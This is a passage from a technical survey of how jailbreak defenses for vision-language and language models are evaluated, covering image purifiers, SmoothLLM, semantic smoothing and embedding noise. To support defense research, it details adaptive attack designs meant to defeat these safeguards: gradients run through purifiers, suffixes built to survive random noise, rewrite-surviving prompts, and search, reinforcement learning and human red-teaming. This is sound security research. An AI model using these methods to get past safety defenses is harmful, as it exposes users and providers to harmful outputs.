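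Wang and colleagues designed their defense, DiffPure-VLM, to address vision-language models' weakness to plain Gaussian noise. Noise raised MiniGPT-4's share of toxic responses from 34.8% to 44.1%, and the six other models they tested also became more toxic. The defense puts DiffPure in front of the model. Because a lightly purified image still contains some noise, they also fine-tune the model's vision encoder on noisy images and safety examples, which takes about three hours on one graphics card.

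They tested the defense on 1,200 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. The table gives the share of toxic outputs for attack images with a budget of 32/255, where $t^*$ is the purifier's noise time on the 0-to-1 scale:

| Model | Ordinary photo | Attack image | Purified, $t^*=0.05$ | Purified, $t^*=0.15$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2-8B, fine-tuned | 29.9% | 70.6% | 33.4% | 32.8% |
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B, fine-tuned | 43.6% | 62.5% | 43.9% | 42.5% |
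| MiniGPT-4-13B, fine-tuned | 16.0% | 53.7% | 13.6% | 11.9% |
| MiniGPT-4-13B, original | 34.8% | 59.4% | 45.5% | 42.3% |

Purification removed nearly all of these images' effect on the three fine-tuned models. But the final rate depends mostly on the fine-tuning. With the purifier, the original MiniGPT-4's rate fell only to 45.5%, while the fine-tuned version's fell to 13.6%, slightly below its rate with an ordinary photo. A company that can't fine-tune its model shouldn't expect the same purifier to achieve the lower figure.

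The 45.5% also conflicts with the earlier results. Wang and colleagues tested the original MiniGPT-4 on the attack images of Qi and colleagues, whose purifier had reduced the toxic share for the 32/255 image to 32.7% at a medium noise level. Wang and colleagues' noise at $t^*=0.15$ is about as strong, but the toxic share was still 42.3%. The two teams used different diffusion models, which may explain the gap. Wang and colleagues also mention that their diffusion model only accepts 256 × 256 pixel images, so they had to shrink each image and enlarge it again, which may add artifacts.

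Testing a purified clean photo would help explain the remaining toxicity. Wang and colleagues purified a noisy photo and got 44.3%, but they report no result for a purified clean one. Without that result, nobody can tell whether the extra toxicity in the original MiniGPT-4 comes from remnants of the attack or from the purifier itself.

The procedure in the appendix purifies a finished attack image and then queries the model with it. Neither the main text nor the appendix describes optimizing an image through the purifier. Lee and Kim's tests on image classifiers show how much stronger an attack can become when its gradients include the purifier.

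An attacker who doesn't know about the purifier could still do better by making larger changes to the image. With a budget of 64/255 and $t^*=0.05$, the fine-tuned MiniGPT-4 gave toxic outputs 30.3% of the time, almost twice its rate with an ordinary photo. Raising $t^*$ to 0.10, the setting Wang and colleagues recommend, reduced the rate to 10.6%. But someone jailbreaking a model has no reason to stop at 64/255, and the tests don't include an image with unlimited changes.

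### Why Gaussian-looking noise is weak evidence

Wang and colleagues argue that they got these results because DiffPure turns an attack pattern into something like Gaussian noise, which the fine-tuned model can handle. They subtract the clean photo from the purified attack image and examine the distribution of the remaining pixel values. One of their measures is kurtosis, which describes how heavy a distribution's tails are and equals 3 for a normal distribution. They count values between 3 and 6 as Gaussian-like.

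This check ignores where the pixels are. Rearranging the pixels of random noise into a chosen pattern would leave the distribution, and therefore the kurtosis, unchanged, so a Gaussian-looking remainder could still contain a pattern that affects the model. Wang and colleagues also compared the vision encoder's representations of the images, and found that noisy photos resembled the purified attack images more than the unpurified ones. That is better evidence, but it again covers only attack images made without the purifier.

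Their theoretical argument has the same limitation. Let $\delta$ be the attacker's change, $\eta$ the random noise, and $L$ the attacker's loss, which is low when the model is likely to produce the harmful text. They argue that

$$\mathbb{E}_\eta\big[L(x+\delta+\eta)\big]\;\ge\;L(x+\delta)+\frac{\sigma^2\lambda}{2},$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise and $\lambda$ depends on how sharply the loss curves. The argument assumes that the attacker chose $\delta$ to minimize the loss without noise. An attacker who expects noise would minimize the left side instead. The inequality says that noise makes a given attack worse, but it doesn't say how low the left side can go.

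### How other defenses were tested

JailGuard flags an input when the model's answers to altered copies of it disagree. *JailGuard* (Zhang and Zhang, 2023) describes 18 ways to alter images and text, 16 of them random. When Wang and colleagues used it to screen inputs to their fine-tuned LLaVA, the share of toxic responses fell from 62.5% to 48.9%, while DiffPure lowered it to 43.9%.

An attacker who knows about JailGuard could evade it by optimizing an image over many random alterations (EOT), which favors images that work under most of them. Such an image would tend to produce harmful answers to all the copies, and those answers might agree closely enough to pass. A test of JailGuard should therefore optimize for both harmful answers and agreement among them.

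*BlueSuffix* (Zhao, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) purifies the image with DiffPure, uses a language model to rewrite the prompt, and adds a short protective text from a small model trained for that purpose. The combination stopped every attack that used only an image or only text. It also cut the success rate of BAP, which combines an optimized image with a rewritten prompt, from 61.02% to 4.65% on LLaVA.

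This is little evidence of how well the image purifier works, because BAP still succeeded 32.47% of the time against DiffPure alone. Zhao and colleagues also found that prompt rewriting worked better when combined with the protective text than with image purification.

They then tried an attack meant to be adaptive, which ran BAP again on the purified images and prompts and sent the results through the defense a second time. The success rate rose only to 5.64%. But they don't describe passing gradients through the purifier, so the attack changed only where the search started and still didn't look for images that survive purification.

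Another result suggests that BAP was a poor test of this defense. On a second set of harmful requests, the defended MiniGPT-4 complied with 16.95% of the plain requests paired with clean images, and with 14.90% when BAP was used. Plain requests also succeeded slightly more often than BAP on LLaVA and InstructBLIP. Since BAP was less effective than no attack, its low success rate can't show how well the defense resists a serious attempt.

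*CODEFEND* (Zhu, Hua and colleagues, 2025) fine-tunes an image-editing diffusion model on pairs of attacked and clean images, and adds a protective text before the user's question. The paper tests this defense on captioning and visual question answering. Attacks meant to force a particular caption succeeded 74% to 100% of the time without a defense, and CoDefend reduced this to 0%. Ordinary DiffPure also reduced it to 0%, so this measure can't show whether CoDefend is better than DiffPure.

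The better evidence for CoDefend is the quality of the answers. BLIP-2's accuracy on questions about attacked images was 31% without a defense, 47% with DiffPure and 66% with the full CoDefend. However, these percentages are consistent with a test of only 32 images, and the training set included images from the same attack. When Zhu and colleagues trained on one attack and tested on others, CoDefend still usually did better than DiffPure. They report no adaptive attack or jailbreak test.

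DiffCAP's evaluation comes closest to a proper adaptive test. DiffCAP adds noise to an image in small steps. After each step, it checks how much the image's embedding, the list of numbers a vision encoder uses to represent it, has changed. Once two successive embeddings are similar enough, it stops adding noise and runs the denoiser. *Diffusion-based Cumulative Adversarial Purification for Vision Language Models* tests this defense against BPDA, using the identity function as a substitute for the purifier, 50 attack steps and three noise draws per step.

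The test covers captioning and question answering at a budget of 8/255, with 100 images from each dataset. LLaVA's caption score, which measures agreement with human-written captions, fell only from 122.2 to 114.9 on one dataset. But the test used the identity substitute, the same shortcut that made DiffPure look much stronger than it was on classifiers. The attack was also weaker when averaged over three draws than with BPDA alone in four of the eight comparisons. This could be chance with so few images, but it is no evidence that three draws were enough.

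The identity gradient also doesn't account for the stopping rule. An attacker could look for an image whose embedding settles early, so that DiffCAP adds too little noise to remove the attack. DiffCAP partly guards against this by setting a minimum amount of noise for budgets above 4/255, but the operator of a real service doesn't know the attacker's budget and would need one setting for all images.

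DiffCAP's jailbreak test is static. MiniGPT-4 gave harmful answers to 16 of 40 requests with an ordinary image, 24 with an attack image and 14 with the purified attack image. The attack added only eight harmful answers, which is less than two standard errors if the two counts are treated as independent, so it is hard to measure how much a defense helps.

| Defense | What it does to the input | Attacks in the test | What the attacker used | Result |
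|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure-VLM | Purifies the image; model fine-tuned on noise | PGD images, 32/255 | The model only | Toxic share of 54–71% falls to 14–44% |
| JailGuard, tested by Wang and colleagues | Compares answers to altered copies | PGD images, 32/255 | The model only | 62.5% falls to 48.9% |
| BlueSuffix | Purifies the image, rewrites the prompt, adds protective text | BAP | BAP rerun on purified inputs | Success rate of 5.64%, up from 4.65% |
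| CoDefend | Cleans the image with a fine-tuned editor, adds protective text | Forced captions | No knowledge of the defense | 74–100% falls to 0%, as with DiffPure |
| DiffCAP, captions and questions | Adds noise until the embedding settles, then denoises | PGD with BPDA and EOT, 8/255 | The defense, with an identity gradient | Small to moderate losses |
| DiffCAP, jailbreaks | Same | PGD images, 16/255 | The model only | 24 of 40 falls to 14 of 40 |

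Published attempts to break these defenses appear to be rare, but that isn't evidence that the defenses are strong. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026), a survey of diffusion models in attack and defense, lists ten papers on attacking vision-language models but only one diffusion-based defense for multimodal models. *Localize and Neutralize* shows that adaptive testing is possible for such models, although its defense masks parts of the encoded image instead of purifying pixels.

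### Designing an end-to-end test

A test of the whole system needs a gradient that runs from the model's text back to the pixels the attacker submits. Let $t$ be one run of the purifier with a particular noise draw. The tester searches for an image $x$ that minimizes

$$J(x)=\mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\Big[-\sum_i \log p\big(y_i \mid t(x),\,q_i\big)\Big],$$

where $q_i$ is a request and $y_i$ is a text that the tester is trying to make more likely. This is the loss that Qi and colleagues used, with three additions: the purifier, an average over its noise, and the requests $q_i$, since they optimized their image without a text prompt. Each step of the search has four parts:

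1. The tester draws noise and runs the submitted image through any resizing and the full purifier, saving the image after each denoising step.
2. They give the purified image to the model and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to its pixels, added up over all the target texts.
3. They carry this gradient back through the saved denoising steps and the resizing to the submitted image.
4. They repeat this for several noise draws, average the gradients and take a PGD step.

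Summing the gradients from all the target texts before backpropagating through the purifier saves a lot of time, because the purifier then needs only one backward pass.

Before attacking the full system, the tester should confirm that the attack works on the model without a purifier. They can then turn the purifier on at a very low noise level, attack again, and raise the noise gradually, starting each attack from the image from the previous attack. If the attack suddenly fails after a small increase, the gradient may be faulty. A gradual decline in attack success is more likely to reflect the purifier's strength.

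The loss also helps explain why an attack failed. Suppose the attack reaches a loss of 1 on the unprotected model but stops at 5 through the purifier. A better image may still exist, so the attack needs more steps, more draws or a different starting point. If the loss reaches 1 on fresh noise draws and the model still refuses the requests, the target texts are probably a poor stand-in for compliance, and the tester should choose others.

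### What such a test would cost

In the DiffCAP tests, running DiffPure once took about 2.3 seconds per image. Computing a gradient with saved intermediate images takes about as long as four ordinary runs: one to go forward, one to repeat the steps, and about two for the derivatives. A rough estimate for the gradient is therefore 9 seconds per noise draw. The vision-language model adds little time, since a gradient for eight short texts probably takes less than a second on a 13-billion-parameter model. But it needs more memory than a classifier, because its weights alone fill 26 gigabytes at 16-bit precision.

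The table assumes ten draws per step on one graphics card. The classifier attack uses 100 steps, as in the tests by Kassis and colleagues, and the jailbreaks use 5,000 steps, following Qi and colleagues.

| Test | Attack images | Steps per image | Purifier gradients | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier | 256 | 100 | 256,000 | 27 days |
| Vision-language model, one image for all requests | 1 | 5,000 | 50,000 | 5 days |
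| Vision-language model, one image per request | 200 | 5,000 | 10 million | Almost 3 years |

A jailbreak image therefore takes about 50 times as much compute as an adversarial image for a classifier. But one jailbreak image can work for many requests, so the whole test may take only a fifth as much compute as the classifier test. Most research groups can run one GPU for several days, and running several purified copies in parallel would shorten the test.

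Making a separate image for every request is a stronger attack, since each image only has to work for one request. The tester can reduce the computation by starting from the shared image, which may already be close to working, and by searching with a shortened purifier, but then has to score the results on the full purifier. Using one draw per step instead of ten would also cut the computation per step by 90%, though the attack may then need more steps.

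### Scoring purified images and sampled replies

In a vision-language model defended by purification, both the purifier's noise and the model's choice of words are random, so the tester has to rerun the purifier and sample a new reply on every try. Suppose an attack image survives purification on one noise draw in ten, and the model always complies when it does. Ten tries with fresh noise have a 65% chance of producing at least one harmful answer. If the tester purifies the image once and samples ten replies to it, the chance is only 10%.

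Sampling several replies to each of several purified copies of an image still helps show where the protection comes from. If some copies nearly always produce harmful answers and others never do, the outcome depends mainly on the purifier's noise. If every copy occasionally produces a harmful answer, the outcome depends mainly on the model's random sampling, and making that sampling less random might help more than a stronger purifier.

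The tester should score at least four kinds of image with the same requests and the same number of tries:

- an ordinary photo without the purifier
- the same photo with the purifier
- an attack image made for the model alone, with the purifier
- an attack image made through the purifier, with the purifier

Comparing the model's responses to the purified and original photos shows whether purification itself makes the model less safe, as noise did in Wang and colleagues' tests. The difference between its responses to the two attack images shows how much the attacker gained by knowing about the purifier.

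The choice of requests also matters, because continuing a text in a toxic way, which RealToxicityPrompts measures, is different from complying with a harmful request. When Zhao and colleagues tested the attack of Qi and colleagues on 40 harmful instructions, DiffPure reduced the attack's success rate on MiniGPT-4 only from 47.5% to 40.0%. The remaining 40.0% could be close to the model's normal behavior, since MiniGPT-4 answered 16 of 40 harmful requests (40%) with an ordinary image in the DiffCAP test. The purifier's effect would be much easier to see on a model that refuses nearly every harmful request when it isn't under attack.

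### What purifying pixels cannot fix

An image purifier does not change the text prompt. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, DiffPure lowered the success rate of the text attack GCG on LLaVA only from 60% to 59%. Another text attack, AutoDAN, succeeded 80% of the time with and without it. An attacker who can choose both image and text will use whichever is less protected, so a service needs a separate test in which the attacker may change both.

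Harmful requests written in large letters inside the image will probably survive purification too. Testers should include such images because they are very easy to make and need no gradients. Testers should report these results separately, since the images exploit the model's ability to read rather than a flaw in how it processes pixels.

Strengthening the purifier until it blurs the writing would also make the model worse at reading signs, labels and documents. Even at its usual setting, DiffPure lowered LLaVA's accuracy on questions about text in ordinary photos from 37.1% to 20.9% in the DiffCAP tests. DiffCAP lowered it to 28.3%. Accuracy on general questions about photos fell less, from 74.5% to 67.3% with DiffPure and 70.3% with DiffCAP. A defender who reports only the general score would miss the larger drop on questions about text.

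## Testing random changes and rewriting of text prompts

An image purifier can't stop text jailbreaks. Most preprocessing defenses against them randomly change the prompt, reword it, or do both. The original evaluations of these defenses mainly used attacks made for the undefended model.

### How SmoothLLM works

Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, set out to stop attacks such as GCG, which add an optimized string of gibberish to the end of a harmful request. The defense has five steps:

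1. Copy the prompt $N$ times, typically up to 20.
2. In each copy, pick a share $q$ of the characters at random and replace them with random characters. The changes can fall anywhere in the prompt, because the defense doesn't know where a suffix begins, or whether there is one.
3. Run the model on every copy.
4. Have a judge decide whether each reply is a jailbreak, and take the majority verdict.
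5. Return a randomly chosen reply that agrees with the majority.

GCG succeeded on 98% of requests against Vicuna, an open chat model, and on 51% against Llama 2. SmoothLLM reduced both rates to below 1% when it used more than six copies of each prompt. SmoothLLM took about four seconds per prompt, while GCG needed about 90 minutes to make one suffix.

A short calculation shows why. Suppose a suffix has 100 characters, any two changes break it, and each character has an independent 10% chance of changing. The suffix works in a copy only if at most one character changes:

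$$0.9^{100} + 100\cdot 0.1\cdot 0.9^{99} \approx 0.0003,$$

or about 0.03%. A sturdier suffix does much better:

| Changed characters the suffix tolerates | Chance that it works in a copy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03% |
| 4 | 2.4% |
| 7 | 21% |
| 10 | 58% |
| 14 | 93% |

To win the vote, the attacker therefore needs a suffix that still works after about ten changes. Ordinary GCG does not optimize for one, because it tunes one exact string and never tests altered versions of it.

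The tests favored the defense in two ways that a real service can't copy. For some of the main results, Robey and colleagues tried a range of settings for $N$ and $q$ and reported the best combination. They also matched the judge to the attack, using a list of refusal phrases for GCG, the safety classifier Llama Guard for PAIR, and GPT-4 for an attack called RandomSearch.

More noise isn't always safer. When 20% of the characters changed, the model often replied that the prompt made no sense, and the keyword judge counted those replies as jailbreaks.

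### Why a persuasive request survives the noise

The same noise has much less effect on a prompt that works through its meaning, because the meaning doesn't depend on any particular letter. For example, changing five of the 54 characters in the harmless role-play request "Pretend you are a pirate and tell me how bread is made" might give "Prete7d you arR a pir%te and tell me hqw bread is ma;e", which is still readable. At 10% noise, a five-letter word has a 59% chance of staying intact and a 33% chance of getting just one wrong character.

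*Breaking the Assumptions* tested this with its static set of fluent jailbreak prompts. The table also covers two defenses that reword the prompt and then take a vote, as SmoothLLM does. SemanticSmooth has a language model rewrite the prompt, while Self-Denoised Smoothing hides 30% of the tokens and has the model fill them in.

| Model | No defense | SmoothLLM | SemanticSmooth | Self-Denoised Smoothing |
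|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 24% | 38% | 32% | 36% |
| Granite 4.1 | 56% | 49% | 62.5% | 28% |
| Four other models | 0% | 0–4% | 0–1.5% | 0% |

Four of the six models refused every prompt without any defense, so only Phi-4 and Granite could show a benefit. SmoothLLM's increase on Phi-4 (p-value about 0.03) is weak evidence of harm, because the audit compares 30 model-defense pairs without correcting for multiple comparisons. Granite's drop from 56% to 28% is too large to be due to chance. Hiding part of a long role-play prompt may sometimes remove enough of the scenario to restore the refusal. But the model can usually infer the rest from the visible 70%, so it tends to rebuild the attack. The defense didn't help Phi-4.

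*CCJA* (2025), which presents an attack that writes coherent prompts, similarly reports that SmoothLLM worked well against GCG but less well against coherent prompts.

SmoothLLM stops some fluent attacks. Robey and colleagues found that it lowered the success rate of PAIR, the prompt-rewriting attack, from 82% to 47% on Vicuna and from 50% to 25% on GPT-4. The reduction is useful but far from the near-immunity SmoothLLM showed against GCG.

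### SmoothLLM's own adaptive test

Robey and colleagues argue in an appendix that GCG can't attack SmoothLLM adaptively, because GCG needs gradients and the defense isn't differentiable. Defenders of image classifiers used to make the same argument, until BPDA made such attacks possible with a substitute gradient. Robey and colleagues then looked for a substitute of their own.

They first tried averaging the loss over garbled copies of the prompt. This failed because changing a character can change how the text splits into tokens, so the copies had different lengths and their gradients couldn't be added together. They therefore built a surrogate that replaces random tokens in the suffix instead of random characters, ran GCG on it, and tried the resulting suffixes on the real SmoothLLM with ten copies. These suffixes were no stronger than ones made for the undefended model.

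*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) repeats this result, and the journal version of the original paper, Robey et al. (2025), still describes SmoothLLM as resistant to adaptive GCG attacks. There are good reasons to doubt the test was strong enough.

The surrogate's noise was probably too mild. In the tests on Llama 2, the average suffix had about 96 characters, and GCG normally tunes 20 tokens, so a token has about five characters. Changing 10% of the characters therefore affects about 40% of the tokens, or eight out of 20, while a surrogate that changes 10% of the tokens replaces only two. A suffix optimized to work with two changed tokens may well fail with eight. SmoothLLM also changes characters in the harmful request, which the surrogate leaves intact.

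The attack used GCG's default limit of 500 steps, the same as against an undefended model, although finding a suffix that works under most random changes is harder. Robey and colleagues don't report a longer run or how often the suffixes beat the surrogate itself. If the suffixes rarely beat it, the search needed more work, but if they usually did, the surrogate was a poor model of the defense.

A better attack is possible because GCG uses gradients only to propose substitutions. It then picks among the candidates by running the model on each one, which works even when the copies differ in length. A tester can therefore take proposals from the surrogate and score them on real character noise, much as BPDA does with images. Two details matter:

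- The score should be the average loss over the copies. The majority verdict stays the same until more than half the copies comply, so it gives the search nothing to follow at first.
- All candidates in a step should face the same pattern of noise, so that a weak candidate doesn't win by luck. The next step should draw a new pattern.

Using ten copies per candidate would increase the number of model runs for 500 steps from 256,000 to about 2.6 million. No evaluation published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have run this attack on SmoothLLM.

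### Rewriting by a language model

SemanticSmooth, from *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (Ji, Hou and colleagues, 2024), rewrites prompts instead of changing random characters. The protected model rewrites ten copies of the prompt, each according to one of seven instructions, such as correcting the spelling, summarizing, paraphrasing or translating. A small trained network chooses the instructions, and it tends to choose heavy changes such as summaries for jailbreaks and light ones such as spelling corrections for ordinary requests.

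Ji and colleagues ran both static and adaptive attacks, so their results are more informative than most. The table gives attack success rates on Vicuna for 50 harmful requests. The AutoDAN attack evolves handwritten jailbreaks by recombining and rewording them. The last column shows how often the model followed the instructions in harmless prompts.

| Defense | GCG, static | PAIR, static | PAIR, adaptive | AutoDAN, static | AutoDAN, adaptive | Instructions followed |
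|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 76% | 100% | 90% | 46.8% |
| SmoothLLM, swapped characters | 0% | 46% | 48% | 56% | 56% | 18.7% |
| One paraphrase by GPT-3.5 | 20% | 36% | 70% | 50% | 60% | 29.8% |
| SemanticSmooth | 2% | 20% | 34% | 26% | 42% | 44.2% |

The static and adaptive columns differ in the first row even though there is no defense to adapt to, so the two tests must have differed in some other way. Comparing each defense with the undefended model in the same column is safer. By that measure, paraphrasing removed 64% of PAIR's successes in the static test but only 8% in the adaptive one. SemanticSmooth removed 80% and 55%, respectively.

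So the static test badly overstated the value of a single paraphrase and, to a lesser extent, that of SemanticSmooth. On Llama 2, SemanticSmooth stopped every static AutoDAN prompt, but AutoDAN succeeded on 18% of requests when it ran against the defended model. SemanticSmooth still did better than SmoothLLM in both adaptive tests on Vicuna, and it interfered with ordinary use much less.

The SemanticSmooth evaluation did not include an adaptive GCG test. The network that chooses the rewrites was trained on other GCG and PAIR prompts, so the static results for those two attacks may not carry over to new kinds of attack. With 50 requests, a rate of 34% has a standard error of almost seven percentage points. The 2025 conference version adds handwritten jailbreaks to the attacks that SemanticSmooth resists.

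Another experiment by Ji and colleagues suggests how to attack rewriting. They paraphrased 100 prompts with GCG suffixes. The suffix disappeared in 17 cases. In the other 83, the paraphrase turned the gibberish into a readable instruction, such as a request for a particular format or a role to play. People shown a model's reply to a GCG prompt and two possible paraphrases of that prompt picked the right one 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The gibberish apparently had some meaning to the model, and rewriting preserved it.

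An attacker with white-box access can also run the rewriter, and could search for a prompt whose rewritten versions jailbreak the model, whatever the original looks like. In the paper's example, a summary of a role-play jailbreak is shorter than the original but keeps both the fictional setting and the instruction to begin the answer by agreeing, so such prompts may not be hard to find. A tester should save and read the rewritten prompts to check whether the defense removed the attack or only reworded it.

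### Noise on embeddings

*Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models* (Hase, Rashid and colleagues, 2025) describes RESTA, a defense that adds noise inside the model, to the embeddings that represent the tokens. RESTA makes ten copies of the user's embeddings and adds random noise to each. It chooses each of the first 20 tokens of the reply by a vote across the copies, and the model then generates the rest from the original embeddings without noise. The idea is that a reply that begins with a refusal usually continues as one.

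Hase and colleagues tested RESTA on stored attack prompts from JailbreakBench, a public collection. The ranges come from two noise levels.

| Attack and model | No defense | SmoothLLM | RESTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG, Vicuna | 94% | 7% | 2–9% |
| PAIR, Vicuna | 84.1% | 65.8% | 30.4–50% |
| RandomSearch, Vicuna | 96% | 68% | 44% |
| RandomSearch, Llama 2 | 69% | 0% | 0% |

The two RandomSearch figures for SmoothLLM come from JailbreakBench. The 68% figure is far above the near-zero rate that Robey and colleagues report for the same attack. RandomSearch combines an optimized suffix with a handwritten template, and noise may break the suffix but leave the template readable. Differences in the judge or in SmoothLLM's settings could also explain part of the gap.

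At the stronger of the two noise levels, RESTA lowered Vicuna's score on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, from 61.5% to 50.3%, and SmoothLLM lowered it to 27.8%. But Hase and colleagues varied the type or amount of noise from attack to attack.

The RESTA paper didn't test an adaptive attack, although RESTA should be easier to attack than SmoothLLM. Its noise doesn't change the number of tokens, so GCG can average exact gradients over many noise draws, as EOT does for images. RESTA also applies only to the first 20 tokens of the reply. GCG normally tries to make the reply open with agreement, which falls within those tokens, but an attacker could instead target 20 harmless tokens followed by the harmful answer. It isn't known whether this works, but a tester could find out by changing only the target text.

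### Denoising text

Some defenses copy diffusion purifiers more closely by damaging the text and then repairing it. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* changes random characters and words in each copy, then applies one of SemanticSmooth's seven rewrites and takes a vote. The repair step gives the model normal text, which should help ordinary users. The paper also argues that repair improves security because it changes the prompt further, but this depends on the change, since correcting a typo in a role-play prompt also changes it further and restores the attack. The paper tests the defense against GCG, PAIR and AutoDAN-Turbo, an automated attack that writes fluent prompts, but PAIR was the only adaptive attack.

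Other text purifiers come from research on classifiers, such as models that label a film review as positive or negative. Alotaibi and Ahmed describe two. The first masks some words and has a language model fill the gaps. The second, DiffuseDef, adds noise to the classifier's internal representation of the text, removes the noise in several steps, and averages the results. Both improved accuracy under attacks such as swapping words for synonyms or introducing misspellings.

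These results provide little evidence about jailbreaks. An attack on a review classifier depends on the choice of words, which a purifier can replace without losing the meaning, whereas a fluent jailbreak works through the meaning that the purifier is designed to preserve.

### Strong white-box attacks on random defenses

In *Towards the Worst-Case Robustness of Large Language Models*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2025) tested how well defenses hold up against the strongest white-box attack they could build. Their attack, I²-GCG, builds on an improved version of GCG and fixes a common fault. GCG optimizes tokens, but the model receives text, which may split into different tokens. Even a small mismatch can ruin the attack, so I²-GCG makes sure that the tokens match.

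This correction alone lowered the robustness of most deterministic defenses by more than 30%. The table gives the share of attacks that failed:

| Defense | Vicuna-7B | Llama2-7B | Llama3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter for improbable text | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Examples of refusals added to the prompt | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Reminder to answer safely | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Optimized protective text (PAT) | 0% | 2% | 0% |
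| SmoothLLM's character noise | 62% | 68% | 64% |
| Random token replacement | 82% | 86% | 82% |
| Random token masking | 86% | 88% | 80% |

The random defenses look far stronger, but Chen and colleagues call the robustness figures for them "extremely loose" upper bounds. They applied these defenses to a safety detector, a model that decides whether a request is harmful, and let the attacker add a 20-token suffix. A plain instruction of a few words can change such a detector's answer, so they think a successful suffix should exist in far more cases than the attack found. They say the randomness disrupted the search.

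The correction in I²-GCG solves a tokenization problem, not the problem of finding a suffix that survives random changes, so the test doesn't show that SmoothLLM protects 62% to 68% of requests. The figures also don't measure how often a chat model behind SmoothLLM would give a harmful answer, because the random defenses guarded a detector. Chen and colleagues respond to the weak attack by using a certificate to calculate a guaranteed minimum for some random defenses.

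They add that the deterministic defenses may still be practical against attackers who don't have white-box access.

To get a tighter estimate, a tester can gradually raise the share of changed characters, as with the noise in an image purifier. If attack success collapses when only 1% of the characters change, the search has probably failed to adapt, since that is an average of one character in a 100-character suffix. The tester should also try fluent prompts at each noise level, because blocking suffixes does little for a service if a role-play scenario still gets through.

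## Setting the attacker's compute, queries and human effort

PGD is a good default attack for images once its gradients are correct. No text attack is as dependable, so a test's result depends much more on which attacks the tester runs and for how long.

### Why a failed gradient attack on text is weak evidence

A gradient predicts the effect of a very small change, but swapping one token for another is a large change, and its effect may be quite different from the prediction. That is why GCG has to try 512 candidates at every step.

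Attackers also optimize a stand-in for what they want, usually the probability that the reply starts with a phrase of agreement. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues, 2024) found that Gemma-7B quickly became likely to produce such a phrase but often refused right after it.

They ran five attacks on ten open models, using 300 harmful requests. GCG succeeded 28% of the time on average. RandomSearch, which needs no gradients, succeeded 89% of the time. On Llama 3 8B, the success rates were 9% and 95%, so a tester who ran only GCG would have concluded that the model resisted 91% of attacks. (RandomSearch's handwritten template probably accounts for part of the gap.)

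Nasr and colleagues also call gradient attacks on text unreliable. Of the 12 defenses they tested, they used a gradient attack against only RPO, where it succeeded 96% of the time. A failed GCG attack may therefore mean only that the search got stuck, although a successful one is as convincing as any other successful attack.

### Search, reinforcement learning and people

The alternatives work directly with text. In each, the attacker proposes inputs, scores the results and uses the best inputs to propose more. Nasr and colleagues ran three versions of this loop.

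In the search attack, a language model reads a selection of earlier attempts and the target's responses, then writes eight new attempts. A second model rates each result from 1 to 10. These ratings can guide the search before any attempt succeeds, which a record of only success or failure cannot do.

The reinforcement learning attack trains the attacking model. This model makes five attempts in a row on the same task, seeing the response and a score after each, and training then makes its more successful behavior more likely. For some defenses, the score used the target model's probabilities for a harmful text, and many commercial services don't reveal these probabilities.

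The human attack was an online competition. Participants could watch the AI agent's reasoning and tool calls as it read their text, and they learned whether they had succeeded. Nobody told them which defense was running, or whether there was one.

| Attack | Feedback | Cost in these tests |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | Gradients and the loss on a target text | 256,000 model runs per suffix |
| Search | Responses, with a rating from another model | Up to 800 queries per scenario, plus calls to the two helper models |
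| Reinforcement learning | Responses and a score designed for each defense | 32 sessions of five attempts per task, plus training the attacker |
| People | The agent's visible actions, and whether the attack worked | More than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes |

Queries differ in how much computation and money they use. A single search query may run an agent through a long task, while a query in a GCG run only computes the loss on a short text. A tester should therefore report queries, computation and money separately.

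### What happened to the 12 defenses

Most of the 12 defenses had reported attack success rates near zero. The table shows the best automated attack result against each. All the filters, and all the prompt changes except RPO, protected an agent running on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Defense | How it works | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Mark the trusted text or repeat the user's request | 95–99% |
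| RPO | Adds an optimized protective text | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on known jailbreaks | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on prompt injections | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on prompt injections | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Filter suspicious text | 90–94% |
| PIGuard | Filters suspicious text | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the input stops a model from repeating a secret key | Attack got past it in every case |
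| MELON | Runs the agent a second time with a dummy request | 95% |

None of the 12 defenses uses random preprocessing or purifies images. The study tested RPO and Circuit Breakers against jailbreaks and the other ten against prompt injections. It therefore doesn't show how often an attack would beat SmoothLLM or a paraphraser.

Its broader lesson still applies, because adaptive attacks on purifiers and on prompt rewriting have also shown that static tests can greatly overstate a defense's robustness. The attack methods are still usable too, since search and reinforcement learning need no gradients through the preprocessor. They also tend to find fluent text, which survives character noise better than a gibberish suffix.

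But fresh randomness would make the search harder. A weak candidate can get a high score from one lucky draw, so the attacker has to run each candidate several times. With ten runs each, 800 queries cover only 80 candidates. Nobody appears to have published such a search against SmoothLLM, so we don't know how much the randomness would hinder it.

The results on GPT-5 Mini were less one-sided. On about 80 scenarios, the search succeeded 75% of the time without a defense and 47% with Spotlighting. That difference is probably too large to be due to chance. Nasr and colleagues believe a larger budget would break this model too, but they didn't test one, so we don't know whether Spotlighting blocked those attacks or only made them take longer.

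### How to count human effort

Nasr and colleagues compared human participants with the search on 29 prompt-injection scenarios that both attempted. The search succeeded in 69% of them, while at least one participant succeeded in every one.

This comparison favors people, because hundreds of them could try each scenario and the search had only one run. Of the three participants who attempted all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the search. Nasr and colleagues found that the search's results varied a lot from run to run, so several restarts might have closed much of the gap. Still, a tester who relied on one automated run would have missed almost a third of the scenarios that people could break.

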